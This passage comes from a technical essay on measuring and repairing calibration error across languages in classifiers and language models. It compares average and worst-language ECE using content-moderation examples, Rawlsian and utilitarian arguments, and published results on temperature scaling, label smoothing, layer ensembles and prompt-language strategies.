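Most deletions in the one language are mistakes, but a report that gave only the overall accuracy would look sound, because that total is less than half a point below the accuracy for the other languages. If the platform deletes the same share of posts in every language, speakers of that language lose harmless posts 5.5 times as often as everyone else. Among deleted posts, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 50 points in that language, 5 points elsewhere, and 5.45 points on average over all deletions.

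Underconfidence instead leaves hateful posts up. Suppose that in another language 1,000 posts have confidences just below the threshold, averaging 80%, and 95% of them are hateful. The platform deletes none of them, so 950 hateful posts stay up. With calibrated confidences, it would have deleted nearly all of those, along with about 50 posts that aren't hateful. This failure lowers recall, the share of hateful posts that the platform deletes, but it doesn't show up in precision, the share of deletions that are right, because precision ignores the posts that stay up. Large platforms' reports under the EU's Digital Services Act give both figures by language for automated moderation, according to Maynard's guide to the data.

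Meta made both kinds of error during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The consultancy BSR later reviewed the company's conduct using internal data and interviews. Human Rights Watch (2022) cites BSR's findings that Meta over-enforced its rules on Arabic posts compared with Hebrew ones, and that it under-enforced them on Hebrew posts, largely because it had no Hebrew classifier. Human reviewers were also part of the system, so the case does not show what miscalibration alone would do.

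### The case for the maximum

Most people use a model in only one or a few languages. Someone whose Tamil posts keep being wrongly removed gets no benefit from accurate decisions in French, so an average over both languages does not describe their experience.

The future mix of languages is also uncertain, but for any mix of the tested languages, the pooled error cannot exceed the worst-language ECE. Current traffic can also be misleading because it partly depends on how well the model works. If half the speakers of the badly served language left the platform, deletions in that language would fall from 1,000 to 500. Overall precision would rise from 89.55% to 89.77%, even though the classifier had not improved for anyone.

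Harm can also grow faster than the error rate. The Intercept (2022) reports BSR's finding that wrongful removals left Meta's users with "false" strikes, which made their other posts less visible. Suppose a platform suspends any account that has three of 100 posts deleted. A harmless post has a 0.1% chance of deletion in most languages and a 0.55% chance in one. If mistakes are independent, a user whose 100 posts are all harmless has a 0.015% chance of suspension in most languages and a 1.8% chance in that language. An error rate 5.5 times as high makes suspension about 120 times as likely.

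Weaker safeguards in the worst language widen the difference further. If appeals restore 80% of wrongfully deleted posts in most languages but only 10% in the worst one, the share of deletions that are wrong and never reversed is 2% in most languages and 49.5% in the worst. The ratio is then about 25 instead of 5.5.

There is some evidence that safeguards are weak where training data is scarce. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. People in all four case studies complained about hate speech and inconsistent moderation, and Tamil and Quechua users were particularly concerned about wrongful removals. EFF, a digital rights group, says that ways to challenge the over-moderation of Arabic have nearly collapsed, and that moderation systems do even worse in less-resourced languages. The EU reports are little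 help to these users because the law requires figures only for member states' official languages.

Languages with many speakers can also have weak safeguards. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* notes that most of Facebook's Mandarin reviewers work in Singapore, while much of the content comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong. None of these works compares the success of appeals with calibration error in each language, so the link between high ECE and weak safeguards is plausible but unmeasured. EFF also describes errors in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Swahili, which arise partly because companies hire few annotators who speak these languages. An ECE computed from wrong labels will be unreliable.

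The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In a case about reclaimed slurs for LGBTQIA+ people, it wrote that judging enforcement of the hate-speech policy as a whole is not sufficient, and that the effects on particular marginalised groups must count. This is a good reason to report results by group, but it does not follow that the worst group should settle every decision.

### Choosing a model by its worst language

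Choudhury and Deshpande make a more general argument for the maximum. They observe that researchers usually pick the multilingual model with the highest average accuracy, without justifying the choice. They instead apply a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that social and economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. For models, this means choosing the one with the highest accuracy in its worst language. The equivalent for calibration is minimising the worst-language ECE.

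Choudhury and Deshpande derive the rule from two main principles. First, a model that does at least as well as another in every language is the better choice. Second, under the least difference principle, if two models differ in only two languages and both of one model's scores lie between the other's, the model with the closer scores is better. They also assume that it doesn't matter which language has which score, and that rescaling all scores while keeping their order should not change the choice. Together with a technical assumption about mixing models, these conditions imply that the best model is the one with the highest minimum score.

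The least difference principle is the weak point of the argument. Suppose one model has ECEs of 30 and 2 points in two languages, and another has 29 and 28. Under this principle the second model is better, although its ECE is only one point lower in the first language and 26 points higher in the second. Anyone who finds that unreasonable can reject the principle, and with it the argument's conclusion. The assumption about rescaling is also doubtful for ECE, because it makes the sizes of gains and losses irrelevant.

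The published results that Choudhury and Deshpande re-examine include both attractive and unattractive trades. XLM-R had the highest average of four models on all nine tasks of a benchmark called XTREME. On three of the tasks, MMTE had a higher minimum:

| Task | XLM-R average | XLM-R minimum | MMTE average | MMTE minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
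| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

For parts of speech, choosing MMTE lowers the average score by 0.3 points and raises the minimum by 27. For names, it lowers the average by 7.1 points and raises the minimum by 2.6, which still leaves the minimum too low to be useful.

Both situations occur in the calibration results of Ahuja and colleagues. On XNLI, mBERT's average error is 1 point lower than XLM-R's, but its error in the worst language is 26 points higher. On XCOPA, mBERT's maximum error is 0.3 points lower, a difference well within sampling noise, but its average error is 3.4 points higher. XLM-R looks like the better choice on both tasks, but a developer who used only the average would pick mBERT on XNLI, and one who used only the maximum would pick it on XCOPA.

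### The case for the average

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to Rawls's rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst possible result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so a person who judged each option by its worst outcome would have to refuse the Chicago job, however unlikely a crash was.

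In another of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The drug would restore one patient to health, but the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under Rawls's rule, the cancer patient gets the drug because that patient is worse off. Harsanyi thinks it should go to the other patient, who would benefit more.

The same reasoning applies to the platform. Suppose it can raise precision either from 45% to 90% in the worst language or from 90% to 91% in all the others, but not both. The last column below assumes that harm to a language's speakers grows with the square of the share of deletions that are wrong.

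| | Wrongful deletions, worst language | Wrongful deletions, other languages | Total | Harm under the squared rule (now = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 550 | 9,900 | 10,450 | 100 |
| Improve the worst language | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 77 |
| Improve the others | 550 | 8,910 | 9,460 | 85 |

Improving the other languages prevents 990 wrongful deletions, more than twice as many as improving the worst language. If every mistake does the same harm, improving the other languages is the better use of the money. Under the squared rule, which crudely represents strikes that build up, improving the worst language does more good.

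If harm grows faster than the error rate, that is a reason to give large errors extra weight, but not to ignore every language except the worst. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, defends a similar position on moral grounds. Under his Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are. A power mean of the per-language ECEs can give large errors this extra weight while still counting the other languages.

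The average is also more stable. Sampling noise inflates the maximum, and a single faulty test can determine it, as may have happened with LLaMA3 in Chinese. A developer who relied on the maximum could choose a model for forty languages because of a formatting problem in one. Choudhury and Deshpande advise examining languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and considering the reliability of their test sets when deciding whether to include them. This screening removes many artefacts, but it also lets developers drop inconvenient languages.

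Rawls proposed judging options by their worst outcomes when people choose basic institutions that they cannot later undo, not for every uncertain choice. These people would not know the probabilities, would have little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, and could face intolerable results. The Chicago job does not fit these conditions well, because the risk of a crash is known to be small and the gain is large. Most choices of classifier also fit poorly, because the developer can replace the model later. A classifier that helps decide whom the police investigate comes closer, because replacing it would not undo a wrongful arrest.

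According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls gave priority to the average or total benefits of a larger disadvantaged group, not to the single worst-off person. The mean ECE of the worst fifth of languages is closer to this idea than the maximum ECE is.

### Does choosing by the maximum level down?

Concern for the worst group could make other groups worse off for no benefit. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that many fairness methods cause it because they aim only to close gaps between groups. Model A from the earlier example has an ECE of 2 points in nine languages and 42 in the tenth. A developer could make its ECE equal across languages by raising the other nine to 42.

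Minimising the maximum does not require this. If some model has the same error $g$ in every group, the lowest achievable maximum is at most $g$. A model that achieves this maximum therefore does no worse in any group than the equal-error model.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) compared minimising the highest group error rate with equalising error rates across groups, using Florida arrest records to predict who would be arrested again. Minimising the highest rate produced error rates from about 29.5% to 32.5% across groups defined by race and sex. Equalising the rates left every group at 38% or 39%, including the groups that had started with the highest error.

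However, minimising the maximum does not rule out levelling down. Model A and its spoiled version both have a worst-language ECE of 42, so a developer who looked only at the maximum would have no reason to prefer Model A. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by selecting, among the models with the lowest maximum error, those with the lowest second-highest error. Choudhury and Deshpande suggest the same approach for languages.

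Diana and colleagues also propose minimising the overall error while keeping every group below a chosen limit. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Fit the model with the lowest weighted error, starting with each group's share of the data as its weight.
2. Increase the weight of any group whose error is above the limit, and reduce any extra weight on groups below it.

The final classifier chooses at random among the models from all rounds. The limit on false-positive rates lets a developer avoid extreme trade-offs between the worst group's rate and overall error. On the Florida data, the model with the lowest overall error wrongly predicted a new arrest for about 37% of the people in its worst group who had none. Eliminating these false positives in every group raised the overall error to 44%, while limiting the rate to 5% raised it only to 39%.

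A model can eliminate false positives by never predicting an arrest, which makes it useless. Similarly, a model can have a low worst-language ECE without being useful, because confidence that carries no information can still be calibrated in every language. A developer who chooses a model by its worst-language ECE should therefore check accuracy as well. The algorithm would also need changes to handle ECE, because it minimises an average of losses on individual examples, and ECE is not such an average.

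Ponti and colleagues tested minimax and capped training by training mBERT to label parts of speech, then evaluating it on languages with few or no relatives in the training data. They tried both methods with two optimisers, an ordinary one and one they designed for this purpose. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What training minimised | Average, no examples | Minimum, no examples | Average, 20 examples | Minimum, 20 examples |
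|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 51.5 | 24.1 | 69.5 | 44.9 |
| Maximum loss, ordinary optimiser | 51.8 | 20.4 | 69.6 | 45.8 |
| Maximum loss, new optimiser | 52.5 | 16.4 | 70.3 | 45.2 |
| Average with a cap, ordinary optimiser | 51.7 | 26.8 | 69.7 | 45.3 |
| Average with a cap, new optimiser | 53.1 | 22.6 | 70.0 | 48.1 |

All four alternatives slightly raised the average, so there was no sign of levelling down, but they did not reliably help the worst language. Both minimax versions lowered the minimum when given no examples in the test languages, while all four alternatives raised it when given 20 examples per language. On question answering without examples, every alternative lowered the minimum share of exactly correct answers, from 42.8% to between 37.4% and 41.0%. One likely reason for the mixed results is that training protected the worst of the training languages, but the test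 languages were different.

These experiments measured accuracy, and improving accuracy for one language can reduce it for another because they share the model's capacity. Calibration need not involve this trade-off, because a developer with enough labelled data can correct the confidence scores for Thai without changing those for German. The trade-off remains when the developer has to choose one model for all languages or divide a limited labelling budget.

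### Which number should decide?

A shop that uses a classifier to sort product reviews can sensibly base its decision on the average calibration error across languages. A mistake moves a review up or down the page, the shop can count its traffic in each language, and it can replace the model if complaints increase. The best weights for the average are each language's share of traffic, since each misplaced review does about the same small amount of harm.

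The maximum deserves more weight if the same company uses a classifier to suspend sellers' accounts. A wrongful suspension can cost someone their income, and sellers may be unable to appeal in their own language. The maximum matters even more if the company is about to enter new countries and cannot predict its traffic. It deserves less weight if the highest ECE is estimated from a few hundred examples, or if a small improvement in the worst language would make calibration much worse in many others.

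Many decisions fall between these two. For these, ruling out any model that exceeds an ECE cap in any language, then choosing the one with the lowest average, often works better than using either number alone. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum standards of this kind for every group, which they call "levelling up". With a cap of 30 points, Ahuja and colleagues' results would favour XLM-R on both tasks. On XNLI, the cap would exclude mBERT because of its 45 points in Thai. On XCOPA, both models would just pass, and XLM-R has the lower average. A suitable cap depends on how much harm mistakes do, and 30 points is far too lenient for deleting posts.

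Reporting both the average and the maximum also helps a developer decide what to fix, because the developer can use them to calculate the average ECE of the languages other than the worst one. On XNLI, mBERT is poorly calibrated in Thai but averages 9.8 points over the other 13 languages, where XLM-R averages at least 12.9. Neither the average nor the maximum alone would show this difference between Thai and the other languages. If calibration were the only concern, the best option might be to use mBERT for the other languages and send Thai to a different model or to human reviewers.

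## Do repairs that lower the average also lower the maximum?

Repairs that lower the average calibration error usually lower the worst-language error too, but often by a smaller proportion. Ahuja and colleagues corrected two models on four tasks in up to seven ways, for a total of 48 results. The worst-language ECE fell in all 48, and the average fell in 47. But the method with the lower average sometimes had the higher maximum. In a 2026 study of prompting, some repairs lowered the average but raised the error of the worst group of languages.

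### Three repairs

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained model's confidence with a single number, $T$:

1. Run the model on labelled examples that were not in its training data, and keep its raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$.
2. Divide every score by $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities: $p_k = e^{z_k/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$.
3. Choose the $T$ that minimises the log loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the right answers.
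4. Use the same $T$ for all later inputs.

If the scores for three answers are 4, 1 and 0, the model's confidence is 94% at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 74% at $T = 2$. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. The labelled examples used to set the temperature can be in English, with all languages sharing one temperature, or in the target language, with a separate temperature for each language.

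Label smoothing instead changes the training target. The target for the right answer is normally 100%, which encourages extreme confidence because the loss keeps falling as the model gets closer to it. Ahuja and colleagues set the target to 90% and divided the other 10% among the wrong answers. They needed only the English training data, and the average accuracy outside English changed by less than one point.

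Few-shot fine-tuning continues training the model on a small set of labelled examples in the target language. Ahuja and colleagues used 2,500 examples per language on XNLI (sentence inference) and MARC (star ratings), but only 100 on XCOPA (cause and effect). This produces a separate version of the model for each language, and its accuracy can rise or fall.

### The average and the maximum after each repair

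These are the results on XNLI, averaged over the 14 languages other than English:

| Repair | Labelled data | XLM-R average | XLM-R maximum | mBERT average | mBERT maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 13.34 | 19.07 | 12.34 | 45.15 |
| Temperature | English | 6.74 | 11.81 | 6.29 | 37.25 |
| Smoothing | English | 6.93 | 12.10 | 10.42 | 38.36 |
| Temperature and smoothing | English | 4.90 | 9.35 | 6.71 | 30.51 |
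| Own temperature | Target language | 5.41 | 9.70 | 4.77 | 29.82 |
| Own temperature and smoothing | Target language | 4.05 | 4.64 | 4.70 | 23.23 |
| Few-shot | Target language | 7.67 | 9.23 | 3.14 | 4.28 |
| Few-shot and smoothing | Target language | 4.37 | 5.73 | 2.55 | 4.26 |

For mBERT, the best English-only repair depends on whether the goal is a low average or a low maximum. Temperature scaling alone has the lowest average, 6.29. Adding smoothing raises the average by only 0.4 and lowers the maximum by almost 7 points, though the mean of the 13 better languages rises from 3.9 to 4.9. A developer who looked only at the average would choose temperature scaling alone, which is slightly better for those 13 languages and much worse for the remaining one.

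With XLM-R, two other methods also rank differently on average and maximum error. English temperature scaling has a lower average than few-shot tuning (6.74 against 7.67) but a higher maximum (11.81 against 9.23). Few-shot tuning adapts the model to each language separately, so its errors vary less across languages than those left by a single English temperature.

The worst language for mBERT after the English-only repairs is presumably still Thai. If so, it is surprising that Thai's error is still 29.82 points with its own temperature. A model that is overconfident by 45 points can be right at most 55% of the time. XNLI has three answers, so a very high temperature would push every confidence down to about 33%, and the error would be at most 22 points if the model did no worse than guessing. A better temperature than the fitted one must therefore have existed. Fitting may not have found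 it because it minimises log loss rather than ECE, or because the search stopped too early. Few-shot tuning lowered the maximum to 4.28 points, close to the 3 or so that sampling noise alone would produce.

For the other tasks, each cell shows the average, then the maximum. PAWS-X (paraphrases) has no results with target-language data because its validation and test sets share sentences.

| Repair | XCOPA, XLM-R | XCOPA, mBERT | MARC, XLM-R | MARC, mBERT | PAWS-X, XLM-R | PAWS-X, mBERT |
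|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 / 29.3 | 23.5 / 29.0 | 9.7 / 13.5 | 11.1 / 17.3 | 4.3 / 5.9 | 10.3 / 15.6 |
| English temperature | 16.0 / 24.0 | 20.0 / 24.0 | 4.2 / 5.8 | 6.1 / 10.9 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 5.6 / 9.8 |
| Smoothing | 5.5 / 9.4 | 12.4 / 15.9 | 7.9 / 10.7 | 6.0 / 12.9 | 3.4 / 3.9 | 5.6 / 8.9 |
| English temperature and smoothing | 4.5 / 7.2 | 6.8 / 8.9 | 4.6 / 6.3 | 4.5 / 10.1 | 4.4 / 5.1 | 5.4 / 7.4 |
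| Own temperature | 16.0 / 24.0 | 20.1 / 24.1 | 3.6 / 4.1 | 4.6 / 8.3 | – | – |
| Own temperature and smoothing | 4.1 / 5.4 | 6.9 / 9.0 | 3.4 / 3.6 | 4.7 / 7.5 | – | – |
| Few-shot | 8.9 / 14.9 | 3.8 / 10.5 | 2.5 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 3.5 | – | – |
| Few-shot and smoothing | 4.4 / 5.7 | 3.5 / 6.7 | 2.6 / 3.3 | 3.0 / 4.2 | – | – |

In seven of the eight combinations of model and task, the English-only repair with the lowest average calibration error also has the lowest maximum. The exception is mBERT on XNLI, the only case with an extreme outlier, where choosing a repair by its average rather than its maximum makes a difference of 7 points in the worst language.

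A developer with only English labels cannot measure the average or maximum ECE across the other languages and might pick the repair with the lowest English ECE. That repair has the lowest maximum in only four of the eight combinations. For XLM-R on XNLI, temperature scaling has an English ECE of 2.0 alone and 4.1 with smoothing, but adding smoothing lowers both the average and the maximum across the other languages.

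The average rose in only one case, XLM-R on PAWS-X with both English-only repairs applied together. It went from 4.28 to 4.44, while the maximum fell from 5.88 to 5.07. The harm was mostly to English, where ECE rose from 1.9 to 6.3. Neither the average nor the maximum includes English.

### Why one temperature cannot fit every language

A single temperature moves confidence in the same direction in every language, so it cannot correct both overconfidence in one language and underconfidence in another. Suppose the earlier classifier, which is always 70% confident, chooses between two answers. It is underconfident in Finnish, where it is right 90% of the time, and overconfident in Malay, where it is right 50% of the time.

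| Temperature | Confidence | Finnish ECE | Malay ECE | Average ECE | Worst-language ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on both languages equally ($T = 1$) | 70% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fitted on Finnish ($T = 0.39$) | 90% | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Separate for each language | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting the temperature on both languages gives a value of 1, which changes nothing, because average confidence already equals average accuracy. Fitting it on Finnish alone doubles the maximum error and leaves the average error unchanged. No shared temperature can bring the average error below 20, because the two languages' errors always add up to at least 40.

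Zhou and colleagues found something similar with real models when they fitted one temperature for all fifteen languages of MMMLU, the translated exam questions. LLaMA3's average ECE rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.4, although its Brier score improved. Before scaling, its average confidence was 19 points below its accuracy in Japanese and 2.5 points below in English, but 2 points above in Yoruba. A temperature low enough to correct Japanese would have made the model more overconfident in Yoruba. Aya was overconfident in every language, and a shared temperature lowered its average ECE from 24.4 to 15.4.

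Languages can also need different amounts of correction in the same direction. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models" in 14 languages. These are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option so that software can compare it with a threshold. Using a separate temperature for each language lowered average ECE from 4.1 to 2.9 points. Applying the English temperature to other languages overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident.

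One possible reason is that temperature lowers middling confidences more than very high ones. With two answers and $T = 1.5$, a confidence of 99% drops by 3.5 points and one of 80% by 8.4. Models tend to have more middling confidences outside English, so the same temperature lowers their confidence more there. For two of the 25 models, no single temperature helped.

Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, sorts the validation examples by confidence and fits the best curve of accuracy that never goes down. Suppose a model is right 50%, 65%, 61% and 85% of the time in four equally large groups with confidences near 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third, so the method merges them at 63%, and the new confidences are 50%, 63%, 63% and 85%. Unlike a temperature, the curve can raise some confidences and lower others, which matters for a language such as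 Bengali, in which LLaMA3 was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

A curve shared by all languages applies the same correction to an answer given with 70% confidence in Finnish as in Malay. On MMMLU, a shared curve lowered LLaMA3's average ECE only to 20.2 points, while Aya's fell to 9.2.

### Taking confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller LLaMA3, and normally only the last one produces the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA3's calibration in English was best at the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier. They suggest that the last layers adapt the output to English. Their method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), uses the earlier layers as follows:

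1. Apply the model's output step to every layer, and record the probability each layer gives to the model's final answer.
2. For each language, compute the ECE of each layer on labelled validation examples, and keep the layers with a lower ECE than the last one.
3. For a new input, identify its language and average the probabilities from that language's layers.
4. If desired, apply a temperature or an isotonic curve fitted for that language.

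The answers themselves do not change. These are the average ECEs on MMMLU:

| Source of confidence | Uses language identity | LLaMA3 | LLaMA3 with isotonic regression | Aya | Aya with isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | No | 22.4 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| Best single layer | No | 14.3 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 10.7 |
| All layers better than the last on average | No | 11.8 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
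| LACE | Yes | 6.0 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 questions per language, a perfectly calibrated model could easily have a measured error of 3 or 4 points, so LLaMA3's 3.1 is about as low as this test can show. But the comparison somewhat favors LACE, which gets a separate isotonic curve for each language, while the last layer gets one curve for all of them. Some of the drop from 20.2 to 3.1 may come from fitting each language separately rather than from using earlier layers. Zhou and colleagues do not report a last-layer result with a separate curve per language, which would settle this.

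LACE's maximum ECE is also unknown, because the paper does not give its ECE for each language. With an average of 3.1 over fifteen languages, the maximum could be as high as 46. The closest evidence comes from a test on school maths problems, but its figures are optimistic because the best single layer for each language was chosen after seeing the results. With confidence measured as the average probability of the words in the answer, the average ECE for languages other than English fell from 40 to 16, and the maximum fell from 69 to 33. The worst language changed from Bengali to Thai, where even the best layer improved ECE by only 10 points.

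LACE can also make calibration worse in English. On the maths problems, it cut the average ECE outside English from 38.4 to 19.3 but raised ECE in English from 14.8 to 18.1. The method should protect English because it keeps only layers that do better than the final layer, but on a small validation set some layers look better by luck.

Real products also have to detect the language. When Zhou and colleagues randomly mislabelled the language of 20% of the MMMLU questions, LLaMA3's average ECE rose only from 6.0 to 6.3. Real language detectors make more of their mistakes on closely related or rare languages, so the effect on the worst language could be larger. For the maths problems, Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model to choose the layer from the pattern of confidences across layers, without the language label. It did about as well as LACE, with an average ECE of 19.3 against 19.1,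 but on open factual questions LACE was nearly 3 points better.

### Repairing the damage from instruction tuning

Developers can also prevent some miscalibration during training. Huang and colleagues tuned three open models on three sets of instructions, with and without label smoothing, and tested them on two benchmarks, one covering 29 languages and the other 42. The table shows average ECE over the 42 languages. Each of the last three columns gives the value without smoothing, then with it.

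| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on Alpaca | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5.1 | 24.2 → 17.0 | 31.7 → 4.4 | 18.5 → 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 19.2 → 15.9 | 5.3 → 4.3 | 6.6 → 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 16.2 → 13.1 | 7.1 → 3.2 | 7.3 → 3.8 |

Tuning without smoothing raised average ECE in all nine cases. Smoothing offset part of the increase in seven of them and all of it in the other two, Gemma2-2B on OpenHermes and on Tulu3. On the 29-language benchmark, tuning raised average ECE in seven of nine cases, and smoothing again lowered it in every case. Accuracy there rose in eight of the nine cases, by up to 12 points. On the 42-language benchmark, accuracy changed by less than 5 points in every case, and by less than ECE did in seven of the nine. In Amharic, tuning Gemma2-2B on OpenHermes raised accuracy from 26.8% to 28.1% and ECE from 7.1 to 18.7.

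The languages with the least text do not always have the highest calibration error. Amharic's error was 18.7, well below the same model's 42-language average of 31.7.

The Amharic results in Huang and colleagues' paper include a clear exception to their claim that smoothing helps consistently across individual languages. For Mistral-7B tuned on Alpaca, smoothing lowered the average ECE from 19.2 to 15.9 but raised the Amharic ECE from 14.4 to 20.4. Doubling the smoothing raised the Amharic ECE further, to 32.1. In Arabic, the same two steps lowered ECE from 33.1 to 21.6 and then to 17.6. The model's Amharic accuracy was about 25%, no better than guessing among four options, so its ECE there is a poor measure of how useful the confidence is. In the other eight Amharic comparisons, the standard amount of smoothing lowered ECE.

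### Confidence estimators that transfer between languages

Some methods use labels in one language to estimate confidence in others. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on French questions and applied it unchanged to five other languages. The probe is a small linear model that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the language model's answer is right. The results below are for Qwen3 8B on open-ended versions of exam questions. The activations came either from the end of the question, before the model answered, or from the end of its answer.

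| Language | Accuracy (%) | ECE, end of question | ECE, end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (training language) | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Spanish | 26 | 25 | 21 |
| English | 40 | 26 | 24 |
| Polish | 23 | 17 | 27 |
| Japanese | 22 | 17 | 31 |
| Russian | 22 | 21 | 42 |

Across the five new languages, activations from the end of the question gave an average ECE of 21 and a maximum of 26. Activations from the end of the answer gave an average of 29 and a maximum of 42, though they were generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Results for French alone would not have shown this difference in calibration, because the ECE for French was 16 with both sets of activations.

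Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transfers best between languages in which the model has similar accuracy. A probe trained where 27% of answers are right will tend to give confidences that suit that rate. Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, since it was almost the same in Polish, Japanese and Russian but ECE ranged from 27 to 42. A probe trained on Russian labels had an ECE of only 14 in Russian. Even so, the French probe was better calibrated in Russian than the probability the model gave its own words, which had an ECE of 62.

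### Changing the language of the prompt

A developer can also translate the question, or tell the model to reason in another language. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, tested several such strategies on nine languages in three groups:

- Bilingual fallback: the model first answers in the language of the question. If its confidence is low, or if its better-calibrated layers confidently favour a different answer, it gets the question again in both that language and English.
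- Two-language reasoning: in groups of languages with a high estimated risk, the model reasons in the language of the question, then in English, and then reconciles the two.

The table gives ECE for Qwen3-4B on Belebele, the reading-comprehension test. The average weights each group by its number of languages.

| Strategy | High-resource (4 languages) | Mid-resource (3) | Low-resource (2) | Average | Worst group |
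|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language only | 9.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Bilingual fallback | 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Two-language reasoning | 7.7 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| Everything in English | 7.4 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

Both adaptive strategies lowered the average calibration error and raised the maximum. The fallback improved calibration for high-resource languages and worsened it for low-resource languages, which is not visible in the average. But it also raised accuracy in the low-resource group from 46% to 71%, and many users would accept somewhat worse calibration in exchange for that. The low-resource group contains only Urdu and Yoruba, so the result may not hold for other languages.

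Translating everything into English gave this model a lower average and a lower maximum calibration error, but the benchmark supplied the translations. A real product would have to produce them, and bad translations could cause errors. The results also depend on the model. For LLaMA 3.1, the bilingual fallback lowered ECE in every group on both benchmarks in the study.

Matching the languages within a prompt does not reliably improve calibration either. Yeom and colleagues found that confidence separated right from wrong answers better on two of three benchmarks when the answer was in the same language as the question, or as the follow-up question about its correctness. ECE did not improve on either of those two benchmarks.

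### How many labels does a language need?

About 500 labelled examples per language are enough for most of the simple repairs. On XNLI, Ahuja and colleagues found that 500 were enough to fit a good temperature for each language. With the 100 examples available for XCOPA, a language's own temperature did no better than the English one, and few-shot tuning lowered XLM-R's accuracy from 74.3% to 67.2%. Few-shot tuning with 2,500 examples on XNLI raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.4%. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend few-shot tuning with smoothing if there is enough data, and otherwise a separate temperature for each language with smoothing, because a temperature is a single number and so is harder to overfit.

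LACE needs a similar amount of labelled data. Zhou and colleagues selected layers using 1,000 labelled examples per language, then repeated the selection with fewer. The overlap between the two selections, measured as the number of layers in both divided by the number in either, was 0.88 with 500 examples, 0.65 with 200 and 0.51 with 100. The labels should also come from the task on which the model will be used. Layers chosen on Belebele lowered LLaMA3's average ECE on the exam questions only to 15.6, compared with 6.0 for layers chosen on exam questions.

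A developer who only needs a reliable cut-off can manage with fewer labels. Du and colleagues first set a threshold at which the answers accepted in English were 95% accurate. The same threshold gave 90% accuracy in Tamil. Choosing a new threshold for each language gave an average accuracy of 93.7% on new examples with 50 labels, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. But software could then accept fewer answers: 85% in English, 73% on average over the languages and 60% in Tamil. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, and neither a new threshold nor temperature scaling can correct that.

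Checking a repair takes more data than making it because of the noise floor. 500 labels can be enough to fit a temperature, but another 500 would not be enough to confirm that the remaining error is below, say, 3 points.

Machine translation of English examples is a cheap source of labels, but a temperature fitted on those examples could leave a model overconfident on text that people write. Du and colleagues found that their models were 1.9 points more overconfident in other languages than in English on human translations, but no more overconfident on translations by a language model. The sets of tasks differed, but overconfidence was also lower on the language model's translations when they compared both kinds of translation of the same questions.

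## What changes when the groups are many and overlap?

With a handful of languages, an evaluator can list every ECE and a developer can fix each language separately. Both get harder when the groups are combinations of features, such as dialect by topic or age by region. Suppose a classifier serves 20 languages and its developer also wants to check ten topics and five age bands. That gives 1,000 combinations of all three features, and 1,385 groups in total if a group can leave out one or two features, like "Tamil posts about sport" or "posts by teenagers". Every post belongs to seven of these groups.

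With many overlapping groups, each combination soon has too few test examples to measure calibration well. If 100,000 examples are spread evenly over 1,000 full combinations, each has 100. With ten bins of 10 examples each and 75% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would then have a measured ECE of about 11 points in a typical combination and about 19 in the worst.

Overlap also makes miscalibration harder to correct. Each language can have its own temperature because a post is normally in only one language. But a political post in a particular dialect would need one correction for its dialect and another for its topic, and the second could undo the first.

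### Calibration in every group at once

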